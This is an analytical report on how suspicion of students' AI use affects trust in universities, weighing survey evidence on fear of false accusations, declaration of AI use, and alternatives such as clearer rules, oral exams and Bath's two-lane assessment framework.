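Suspicion could lead to more suspicion. Students who expect a false accusation may hide permitted AI use and stop asking lecturers what the rules mean. Lecturers would then know less about how their students work and have more reason to suspect them. There is good evidence that many students fear a false accusation, and some evidence that fearful students are less willing to declare AI use. The later steps are plausible but mostly untested.

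### Fear of a false accusation

The main British figures come from Studiosity's *Student Wellbeing* (2026), which reports a YouGov poll of 2,373 students at UK universities in October and November 2025. Among those who used AI for their studies, 75% felt some stress about detectors wrongly flagging their work. Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026) called this "significant stress", but 37% of these AI users were only slightly stressed, while 23% were moderately stressed and 15% very or extremely stressed. Since 71% of all the students used AI, the very or extremely stressed were roughly one in nine of those polled.

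Students also chose the three things about using AI that they found most stressful. "Being accused of cheating when I did nothing wrong" came first with 52%, while 15% chose getting caught cheating. The 15% is probably too low, because choosing that answer comes close to admitting to cheating. The figure for false accusations was also 52% among Australian students, according to Times Higher Education's *AI ‘double-edged sword’ increases anxiety among students*.

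Studiosity, which wrote the questions with advice from YouGov, sells study support that includes AI feedback, so it has a commercial interest in universities worrying about detectors. Four of the five possible answers to the detector question counted as stress, which makes 75% easy to reach, so the 15% is more useful.

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh held focus groups with 95 undergraduates in spring 2025. The students were as anxious about baseless accusations as about getting caught, according to The Conversation's *University students feel ‘anxious, confused and distrustful’ about AI in the classroom*. Many thought lecturers opposed ChatGPT but had not made the rules clear. *Connecting with Students in AI-Inflected Learning Environments* (Silva, 2025) reports that both enthusiasts and reluctant users described anxiety and distrust. Focus groups can't show how common such feelings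 are, and the researchers had no similar groups from before ChatGPT for comparison.

Actual accusations seem to do lasting damage. *Accused* (Gorichanaz, 2023) reviewed 49 Reddit posts about accusations of using ChatGPT. Students wrote that an accusation harmed their relationship with the lecturer, and some were surprised because they had thought the lecturer trusted them. But students who feel wronged are probably more likely to post than those who were guilty.

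### Do students hide AI use that is allowed?

In a Times Higher Education opinion article, *When it comes to AI, faculty are from Mars*, Kamel (2026) writes that 62% of students felt their lecturers viewed them with automatic suspicion, and that 57% hid their AI use even when they believed it was legitimate. Kamel attributes both figures to "a study of teacher-student relationships" but doesn't give its authors, sample or country. Searches found no study with either figure.

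The closest match is Luo (2024), *How does GenAI affect trust in teacher-student relationships?*. Luo complains of a lack of "two-way transparency", and Kamel similarly objects that students have to declare AI use while lecturers rarely do. But Luo interviewed only 11 students, at a university in Hong Kong, and reported neither percentage. The two figures shouldn't count as evidence unless someone identifies their source.

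Luo's interviews do show how students can come to hide their AI use. The university gave its students access to ChatGPT and allowed "ethical and appropriate" use. One frequent user still avoided it for assignments, and even turned off Grammarly, because the policy was vague. Another student worried that declaring ChatGPT use would look like using it too much, even though the professor explicitly allowed it for brainstorming, grammar and structure. The same student felt comfortable declaring AI use to a different professor, who had practised with ChatGPT in class and warned that detectors make mistakes.

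Such worries have some basis. *Students' intentions to truthfully declare generative AI use in higher education assessment* (Liu, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which teachers tended to give second-language writing lower marks when they knew AI had been involved. The lecturers Luo and Dawson interviewed also sometimes marked down AI use that the rules allowed.

Students often fail to declare AI use, but it is hard to say how much of this comes from fear. Loughborough University's *Disclosure Will Fail If AI Use Feels Like Confession* (2026) cites a study by Gonsalves in which 74% of students did not make a required declaration, and rightly warns that some may have misunderstood the rule, forgotten it or deliberately hidden misuse. In *Participatory, not Punitive* (2026), students on a design course hid their AI use because they knew it was forbidden, weren't sure whether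 it was, or felt guilty about not managing alone. A more trusting lecturer might help students who were unsure or felt guilty, but those who knew they were breaking a rule would still have a reason to hide it.

Two Chinese surveys tried to measure the role of fear. Du and He (2026), in *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use*, surveyed 546 students. Those who feared being judged negatively were less willing to disclose AI use, and those who felt they could speak without bad consequences were more willing.

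Liu and colleagues surveyed 466 students in July 2026, all of whom had declared AI use before. Students who thought an honest declaration would expose improper use were less inclined to make one (a correlation of −0.35), while those who thought the university would detect undeclared use were more inclined to be honest (0.38). Checks may therefore encourage openness if students believe an honest declaration will get a fair hearing. Liu and colleagues warn of a "transparency trap", in which a university demands honesty while students expect any declaration to bring an investigation or a lower mark.

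The survey is much less informative about punishment. Students who expected harsher penalties for not declaring AI use were more willing to declare it (0.43), but this association turned negative once the researchers adjusted for students' other expectations. The researchers caution against concluding that harsher penalties discourage honesty. Both surveys measured intentions at a single point in time, so they can't show that fear changes what students do.

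### Less contact and less information

At Pittsburgh, Silva found that students who were stuck would rather ask a chatbot than a human expert. Some found office hours intimidating because professors might be "demeaning", while a chatbot was "not going to judge you". This fits the idea that suspicion drives students away, but many students were nervous about office hours long before ChatGPT. Otley (2026) also points out in *Students just need to know where they stand on AI* that a chatbot is available at eleven at night.

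*To Police or to Guide* (Gu, Santo and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that students now ask lecturers and other people for help much less often, largely because they have AI tools. There is little evidence that suspicion explains this apparent decline. An anecdote from Otley, an officer at a Manchester students' union, better fits that explanation. As a student, she lost count of the friends who asked her, "am I going to get done for this?", although a lecturer could have answered with more authority.

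It is even less certain that silence makes lecturers more suspicious. *How teachers build trust with students in the presence of GenAI*, based on focus groups with lecturers at Lund University in Sweden, only conjectures that a lack of conversation about AI affects trust. The lecturers thought a great deal about AI's influence on teaching and assessment and were often unsure what to do about it.

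Suspicion also burdens lecturers. An American educator wrote in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) about spending 15 minutes trying to find out whether AI had written a paper, and said that great work now brings scepticism instead of joy. Doing this for 200 essays would take 50 hours. The 13 American computing lecturers whom Gu and colleagues interviewed reported that policing AI use took extra work and damaged their relationships with students. Most had focused on making assessments AI-proof, for example with paper exams. This protects the marks, but it doesn't directly help a student who asks a chatbot to fix every error during the term.

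When students feel their honesty is suspected, lecturers may sometimes be doubting the assignment instead. *Trust, Technology and Tension* (2026), an article from the University of New England in Australia, describes Nina Bhardwaj's ongoing interviews with students and lecturers across Australian universities. She expected to hear mostly about cheating and detection, but her preliminary findings suggest that lecturers are asking whether a strong assignment still proves understanding, and that students set their own limits on AI use, often according to risk and what others do. The article doesn't give the number of interviews.

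### The "pedagogy of suspicion"

Cartwright (2026), who teaches law at Leeds, argues in *Academic integrity has become a pedagogy of suspicion* that suspicion of students goes well beyond AI. At first, universities often used plagiarism software on students they already suspected. They now scan everyone's work, monitor attendance, analyse engagement data and investigate AI use. Cartwright accepts that each practice may be justified on its own, but thinks that by combining them universities treat students as risks to manage.

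In Cartwright's experience, some students accused of misconduct set out to deceive, some could have done more to follow the rules, and others tried their best but didn't know the conventions. Universities struggle to tell these groups apart, and they also scrutinise students unequally. A student whose well-educated parents correct her essay is less likely to attract suspicion than one who gets similar corrections from a free chatbot.

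Cartwright therefore wants universities to teach and mark referencing, paraphrasing and responsible AI use like any other skill. Students who lacked these skills could still fail a module, but universities would not investigate every mistake as a possible moral failing. Deliberate cheats would still face a disciplinary process.

This would work well for referencing, because a marker can see a bad reference. One reader of the essay described a student whose report got a very high score from plagiarism software because the student didn't know how to paraphrase. The reader taught them how. But an essay written by a chatbot may have perfect references, and a marker who looked only at visible skills would reward it. Cartwright says only a "small number" of students knowingly deceive, but gives no figure. Survey estimates of cheating with AI range from about 6% to 22% of students, and the upper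 end would be hard to call small.

Another reader said that the vast majority of first-year students have to learn the conventions. If so, prior knowledge explains less of the inequality than Cartwright thinks, but the case for teaching these skills to everyone is stronger.

### The case for checking students' work

Checks may deter students who would otherwise cheat. Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’* (2025) reports that many students in the YouGov poll thought universities were poorly equipped to detect AI. In Studiosity's survey, 21% agreed that they would use AI to write their papers if there were no rules, as did 41% of regular AI users, which suggests that rules restrain a sizeable minority. The question removed the rules themselves, and using AI would not be dishonest if nothing forbade it, so the 62% who disagreed are weak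 evidence for Studiosity's view that most students value honesty regardless of enforcement.

Some direct evidence that detection deters students comes from plagiarism. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a 2008 study of medical students in which plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% across successive cohorts after detection software and penalties were introduced. The cohorts may have differed in other ways, but the drop is very large. AI detectors may deter students less, because they provide no copied source to show a misconduct panel.

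Checking for AI use can also make students more open about it. In *AIDetection* (2025), a lecturer describes a writing course that allowed AI if students acknowledged it, a condition they largely ignored. The lecturer looked for signs of AI in their essays, such as unusual characters, and surveyed the class on when to acknowledge it, then gave them the correct answers. Students who had used AI without saying so had to email the details. Everyone whose work had raised suspicion turned out to have used AI, and students acknowledged it correctly in later work.

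Critics of suspicion would expect the opposite result. But most of the students had struggled to apply the policy, so the explanation may have helped as much as the check. The lecturer also asked students for an account of what they had done, which is much less frightening than a disciplinary hearing. The result comes from only one class, and the lecturer who reported it had built the detection tool.

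Honest students have their own reasons to want checks. Some at Pittsburgh had asked classmates for help and found that those classmates had "just used ChatGPT" and not learned the material. Others saw AI use in group projects as "a giant red flag", and one had to double-check a partner's work. In Studiosity's survey, 35% said that other students using AI to get better grades was among their top three worries. Lecturers' suspicion didn't create this distrust, and abandoning checks could make it worse.

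One of Luo's students was so afraid of an investigation that she avoided AI tools. She also thought it unfair that others could generate whole essays and "still get B+ without getting caught", and wanted lecturers to be able to recognise such work. An accurate check would address both concerns by protecting her from false accusations and unfair competition. Her complaint about grades is realistic, as a student in *Participatory, not Punitive* got 80% for an assignment that AI had written entirely, against the course's rules.

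Unchecked misuse can also harm the students who cheat. One lecturer told Gu and colleagues about students who seemed to have cheated their way through earlier courses and now "don't know anything". They were stuck in a course that assumed skills they didn't have. If they graduate anyway, employers have less reason to trust the degree, even when an honest classmate holds it.

These arguments support accurate checks much more than general suspicion. A check deters cheating only to the extent that honesty lowers a student's risk of an accusation. If lecturers were as accurate as the German ones in Ramos's review and reported every essay they suspected, a student who stopped cheating would reduce her risk of an accusation only from 57% to 36%. Harsh penalties can also backfire. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which students were least likely to report classmates' cheating when the punishment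 was most severe.

### Strict and lenient rules compared

No study appears to have compared misuse, learning and trust under stricter and looser approaches to AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) randomly allowed or forbade AI in supervised sessions at Middlebury College to test what students learned. No marks were at stake, and two supervisors in each room watched for forbidden use, so there was little need for suspicion afterwards. *Can Humans Detect AI?* comes closer because it warned only some of its volunteers about AI detection. But it examines how they write with AI, so it can't show how such warnings affect honesty or trust over a term on a real course.

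Comparing AI misuse in existing strict and lenient courses could be misleading. Lecturers who have caught many students misusing AI are more likely to introduce strict checks, so strict courses might have more misuse even if the checks reduced it. Students who want to use AI may also choose lenient courses, which would make strictness look more effective than it is.

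## What could replace suspicion?

Many students don't want universities to simply stop checking for AI use. In the summer of 2026, the Office for Students and Advance HE, a charity that works to improve higher education, asked students and staff how universities were responding to AI. Many of the students were frustrated that their universities seemed unable to tell human work from AI work, according to *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), an article about the research. Some felt pressure to use AI even when they doubted it would help them learn, because it saved time or seemed the surest route to a good grade.

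The Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026) draws on conversations with more than 300 people between June and September. According to McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector*, they included 91 students or student representatives and came from at least 127 institutions. Conversations like these can't show how common a worry is, and people who come to an event about AI probably have stronger views than most.

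The Office for Students and Advance HE conclude that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without the knowledge those assessments are meant to test. They add that universities usually can't prove whether a student followed the AI policy. McVitty, who edits Wonkhe, found the conclusions fairly obvious. She thought advice on how to make changes would help more, because universities have little money for changes and some of their staff resist them.

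### Clear rules for each task

The easiest remedy is to tell students exactly what they may do. The University of Glasgow's *GenAI for Assessment Guidance in Academic Year 2026-27* asks staff to explain, before students start an assessment, whether and how they should use AI. Wonkhe recommends separate guidance for each stage of the work: interpreting the brief, research, structuring, drafting and checking. The history student who had a chatbot reorder her essay would then only have to check the guidance on structuring.

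Unclear rules cause trouble. One student in Wonkhe's focus groups asked her department whether she could use AI, and it sent her to the academic integrity lead, who also ran the module. He told her to ask the academic integrity lead, even though he held that role himself. She gave up and stayed up all night doing the assignment without AI. HEPI's *Ethical AI in higher education* links vague messages from universities to a "low-trust culture" in which students hide even legitimate AI use.

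It is less certain how much clear rules would improve behaviour. Most AI users in the Napier survey said they would obey an explicit ban, so rules probably have some influence. But when a lecturer bans AI for a take-home essay, students who obey may get lower marks than those who don't. A clearer ban could even widen this gap, because cautious students who use AI while the rules are unclear would stop.

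A strict ban can also take away support from disabled students. One student with dyslexia told Wonkhe that she gave Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, the learning outcomes for a 6,000-word dissertation, had it build a framework, and then wrote within it. She felt this helped her understand and remember her work better. That is only her impression, but a lecturer who forbids using AI for structuring should be able to justify that rule to students like her.

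Wonkhe suggests that lecturers on the same degree programme could agree on a shared position in a ten-minute conversation each year. That seems optimistic when some want to ban AI and others want to teach with it. Detailed rules also need frequent revision. The University of Bath's *Two-Lane* (2026), an explanation for students, gives this as the reason the university dropped a system that sorted assessments into Types A, B and C, with fairly specific rules for how students could use AI in each.

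### Declarations by students and lecturers

A declaration takes a student a few minutes and gives the marker information that no detector can provide. Wonkhe nevertheless argues that universities should replace declaration forms with better guidance, because the forms penalise honest students and catch none of the heavy users. One postgraduate had to sign a statement that she had not used AI, although one of her tutors had encouraged her to use it as a guide. A languages student avoided AI partly because declaring it might affect her marks.

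These accounts show that a badly designed form can punish honesty or invite lying. Wonkhe also concludes that declarations catch no heavy users, but it infers this from the reasonable assumption that such students are the least likely to be honest, and the accounts don't show it. Students are more likely to answer truthfully when the assessment allows AI and the form asks what they used it for than when the form asks them to swear they used none. Even then, the marker has to ignore the declaration when judging the quality of the work, and Luo and Dawson's interviews suggest that some lecturers find this hard.

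Lecturers could declare their AI use too. Students in Wonkhe's research complained that some staff forbade AI but used it themselves to write feedback, and one asked for "that kind of reciprocation". The Office for Students and Advance HE say that good practice is likely to include telling students where and how lecturers used AI in teaching materials and feedback. This would be fair, and it might make declaring AI use feel more normal. It could also backfire if students who spent weeks on an essay learn that a chatbot wrote the comments.

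### Training

Training in "AI literacy" aims to help students use AI effectively and responsibly, and to help lecturers teach and assess students who use it. Most students in the Office for Students research felt strongly that they would need such skills after university. Training could also prevent accidental misconduct, since many students are unsure what the rules allow.

The effect of a course on using AI critically is harder to predict for deliberate misconduct. One postgraduate who averaged 80% told Wonkhe that, in modules they disliked, they had AI do as much of the work as possible and only checked for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), bias and other things that might lower the mark. The course would teach this kind of checking. That would help honest students avoid errors, but it would also help dishonest students remove the invented references that reveal misuse.

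Staff training takes a lot of time. *Teaching in the Open Lane* (Mason, Piwek and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides from the University of Bath, records workshops for 250 academics in 13 departments and schools in a single year. *Learning in the Open Lane* (Fern, 2026) describes how 14 Bath academics also spent two days each in July designing courses and assessments for students who use AI, a total of 28 working days before any teaching or marking.

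Students who can't pay for the best tools may gain less from training. One postgraduate in Wonkhe's research couldn't afford about £30 a month and combined the outputs of several free chatbots instead. Universities could solve this by paying for licences. Licences wouldn't help students who object to AI on principle, though. A students' union officer told Wonkhe that some applicants were avoiding universities whose modules encourage AI use.

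### Assessment that records or discusses the process

A lecturer can also ask students to show how they reached the result. A design student in Wonkhe's focus groups had to keep a research folder of 100 to 200 pages, with analysis on every page. An English literature student had to further develop the ideas in one of her earlier blog posts. Others proposed handing in notes with an essay, or answering questions about it.

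Written records are the weaker form, because AI can write them too. One art and design student realised that ChatGPT could produce a good portfolio submission from the module handbook and a diary of her progress. Even if the diary was honest, the portfolio no longer showed that she could reflect on her own work.

A live discussion is harder to fake. Mason and colleagues describe a final-year unit in sports performance at Bath where students discuss the case of an invented athlete, such as a 20-year-old netball player returning from injury. Each student takes a role, such as physiotherapist, psychologist or head coach. They prepare alone and hold a 20-minute case conference as a group. Each student then records a presentation proposing a treatment and explaining how the conference influenced it. AI can help with the preparation and the script, but students have to speak for themselves in the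 conference.

Students called the task realistic and enjoyable, and one found it harder than expected to balance everyone's opinions. The staff who designed the assessment reported these comments, which describe the experience rather than what students learned. The recorded presentation seems to determine the whole mark, so a student who contributed little to the conference could still have AI write a polished account of it.

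Wonkhe therefore recommends at least one moment in every module when students have to account for their work in person, even if only for five minutes. Five-minute conversations with 200 students would take nearly 17 hours, not counting gaps and missed appointments. A lecturer could save time by talking to a random fifth of the class about each piece of work. A student who had AI write ten pieces would still have an 89% chance of at least one conversation (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

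Failing to explain an essay doesn't prove that AI wrote it. In Wonkhe's survey, 38% of students said they sometimes submitted work they couldn't fully explain without going back to their sources. One postgraduate remembered the main argument of an essay but not how she had argued it. A lecturer who treats a hesitant answer as proof of AI use would therefore accuse honest students. Giving the conversation its own marks is safer, because a student who can't explain her essay then loses those marks whatever the reason, and the lecturer doesn't have to accuse her of anything.

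Some students understand their work but can't show it by speaking. A mature student told Wonkhe that an interview-style assessment had distressed many classmates and hadn't reflected her knowledge, because she expresses herself better on paper. Dickinson and Marshall (2026), who wrote about the research for Wonkhe, report that students preferred conversations to presentations and wanted several low-stakes attempts before one that counted. They also wanted to explain their work to each other routinely. Practice would help with nerves, but probably not enough for everyone, so some students would need another way to show what they know.

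### Does assessment design matter more than AI policy?

Wonkhe concludes that assessment design, not AI policy, determines whether students use AI to learn or merely to produce work. Its best example comes from a focus group with two students at the same university. A maths student was careful with AI because she had an upcoming exam on similar material. A computing student, whose module had only coursework, let AI structure her assignment while she worked "on autopilot".

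Dickinson and Marshall call the exam the single difference between the students, but the students also took different subjects and may not have liked them equally. A biomedical science student provides better evidence because the same person used AI differently for exams and coursework. Before an exam, this student had AI explain the material, argued with it and had it ask questions until the student could answer without help. For coursework, the student just wanted help to "get the thing finished". Still, this is one person's account, and the focus groups consisted mostly of student representatives, who are probably more engaged than their classmates.

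The survey of 1,055 students at 52 providers is larger but doesn't test the conclusion directly. Students who believed their course mainly rewarded outputs used AI about twice as much as those who felt it valued thinking, but the conclusion is about what students use AI for, not how much they use it. The influence could also run the other way, if students who get good marks for AI-assisted work then decide their course doesn't reward thinking.

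The sample may also be unusual, because Wonkhe recruited it through students' unions. Even among students who felt least part of a community at university, 33% said they didn't use AI for assessments, whereas only about 6% of students in HEPI's survey had never used generative AI for assessed work.

The comparison with policy is the weakest part of the argument. Nearly every university has an AI policy, so the survey included few students without one for comparison, and it didn't compare strict policies with lenient ones. Some of Wonkhe's own results suggest that rules matter. The group most likely to use AI for drafting, 17% of the sample, gave their assessments the lowest ratings but also found the rules the least clear.

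Assessment design probably matters a lot, because a student who expects to work unaided later has a reason to learn now. But the evidence doesn't show that it matters more than policy. Dickinson and Marshall say their findings are not an argument for more exams, since students described timed, closed-book exams as tests of memory. Yet an exam made both the maths student and the biomedical student study properly, so course teams that replace exams need something students take as seriously.

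### Secure assessment and Bath's two lanes

The Office for Students and Advance HE say that secure assessment will often be the most effective approach, because it gives high confidence that students are showing their own knowledge. Fleming and Harrison-Graves list exams, presentations, performances and practical assessments as examples. A presentation is only secure if students have to answer questions, because AI can write a script for them to memorise.

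Since September 2026, the University of Bath has divided all assessments into two "lanes". In the closed lane, the university forbids generative AI and designs the assessment so that students can't realistically use it, as in an invigilated or oral exam. The open lane, where students may use AI, covers everything else, including all written coursework and any test in which a student could feasibly reach a chatbot. Bath therefore has no equivalent of Manchester's "AI Prohibited" essay written at home.

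Lecturers choose the lane by asking whether students can demonstrate what the course is meant to teach, whatever tools they have. If not, the assessment has to be closed. The University of Bath's staff guidance, *Teaching and assessing in the Two-Lane framework* (2026), avoids detailed rules because the technology changes too quickly.

Like Bath, the University of Auckland has a two-lane approach, which it credits to the University of Sydney. Auckland's senate endorsed it in November 2025, according to *Two Lanes, One Question*, an article from the university's students' association (AUSA). HEPI's *AI, assessment and belonging* (2026) predicts that offering both AI-free and AI-supported assessment will become normal practice.

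Fleming and Harrison-Graves write that the model has made Bath's assessments more resilient. They wrote this in November 2026, about two months after the new lanes took effect for students, so they were probably judging the design rather than reporting a measured result.

### One essay in both lanes

Suppose a first-year history module sets a 2,000-word essay on how far Germany was responsible for the First World War. If the module is meant to teach students to build an argument unaided, the essay belongs in the closed lane, because a chatbot can build the argument for them.

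In the closed lane, the lecturer might hand out six historical documents a week before a two-hour essay exam. A student can still prepare at home by having a chatbot explain the alliances of 1914 and test her on them, but in the exam room she has to decide for herself where to put her best objection. Her essay will be shorter and rougher than one written at home, but the lecturer can be fairly confident that the argument is hers.

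The closed essay tests less of what historians do, because students don't search for sources, follow up a surprising footnote or rewrite an introduction after a week's thought. Students who write slowly or panic in exams will do worse than they would at home. Those who rely on AI to organise their thoughts will lose that help, although universities have established adjustments for exams, such as extra time. Wonkhe points out that extra time gives almost no help with organising coursework.

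If students on the module are instead expected to judge competing interpretations with whatever tools a historian would use, the essay can go in the open lane. The student writes at home and may have a chatbot reorder her argument, as long as she acknowledges it. A well-structured essay then no longer shows that she can structure an argument herself, so the lecturer shouldn't give her marks for that skill.

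The lecturer will probably want to change the task as well. She could borrow from Bath's case conference and have groups debate the question in a seminar, with each student defending one country, then ask for an essay on how the debate changed their view. Students could still give their notes to a chatbot and submit what it wrote, but they would already have argued the case themselves, and the lecturer could give marks for that.

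Marks in the open lane may favour students who use AI heavily and well. In Wonkhe's survey, women were less likely than men to use AI for assessments, by more than 20 percentage points. If AI raises marks, men would gain more from the open lane on average, at least until more women use it. Bath lets students who object to AI ask for an alternative when a task requires it, but if a task only permits AI, they may get a lower mark than classmates who use it.

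### Málaga's turn to oral exams

The University of Málaga, in southern Spain, has a new assessment framework for 2026–27 that gives oral exams more weight, explains how students can use AI as an aid and sets limits (Stuber, 2026, *90 per cent of the work Malaga University students submit*). Sara Robles, the dean of philosophy and arts, told Stuber that the university's assessment was "very text-based" and needed rethinking.

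The headline says that 90% of submitted work "relies on" AI. According to the article, the university's internal surveys for 2025–26 found that 90% of the work showed "clear evidence" of AI use, which is a weaker claim. An essay in which AI corrected the spelling could show evidence of use without relying on AI. Stuber also notes that detecting AI doesn't always mean fraud or plagiarism.

Even the weaker claim is hard to interpret without knowing whom the surveys asked and what counted as evidence. If lecturers estimated the share, the figure has the same weaknesses as their other guesses. If students reported their own use, "clear evidence" is a strange description of their answers. A detector could have produced the figure, but then the university wouldn't have needed a survey. The 90% shouldn't be treated as a measure of misuse, or even as a reliable measure of use.

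Unsupervised essays would be weak evidence of understanding even if AI had helped with only half of them, so the case for oral exams doesn't depend on the figure. Examining 200 students for 20 minutes each takes about 67 hours, the same as marking 200 essays at 20 minutes each. If the oral replaces the essay, the lecturer may lose little time, but a second examiner would double the staff hours. Examiners also can't mark anonymously, so a student's accent or confidence may influence the result.

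In Wonkhe's survey, oral exams were more strongly linked than any other format to students' confidence that their studies were preparing them for a career. Essays were the only format with a negative link. This is encouraging, but courses with oral exams may differ in other ways, such as having smaller classes.

### Does secure assessment end suspicion?

Secure assessment can make it unnecessary to suspect the marks it produces, if the supervision works. In *Keeping the learning real in the AI age requires coordination*, Abrahams and McVitty (2026) call closed assessments hard to deliver at scale and "increasingly vulnerable", based partly on three round tables with university leaders and student representatives. Abrahams works for the study-support company Studiosity, but Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) reports a similar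 warning from an assessment expert, who says AI built into glasses has dealt a "death blow" to exams as we know them.

In the open lane, lecturers no longer have to ask whether a student used AI. They may still wonder whether the student acknowledged all of it, since Bath requires acknowledgement and still treats some conduct as an offence in both lanes. This is a smaller problem than policing a ban, because students who are allowed to use AI have less to hide, although they may still not declare heavy use if they fear a lower mark.

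Students may also go on suspecting each other. Suppose two students score 50 in a closed exam. On a take-home assessment, one gets 75 with a chatbot's help and the other gets 55 without it. If the two assessments count equally, the students finish with 62.5 and 52.5, which in Britain is the difference between an upper and a lower second. The second student could reasonably feel that her classmate got the better result because of the chatbot, even though nobody broke a rule.

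A university could limit this by giving closed assessments more weight, or by requiring students to pass them whatever their other marks. Students gain less by having AI write the rest of their work when more of the degree depends on secure marks. Auckland is committed to assessing capabilities across a whole degree programme, so it could in principle test each important skill securely at least once and leave the rest of the work open.
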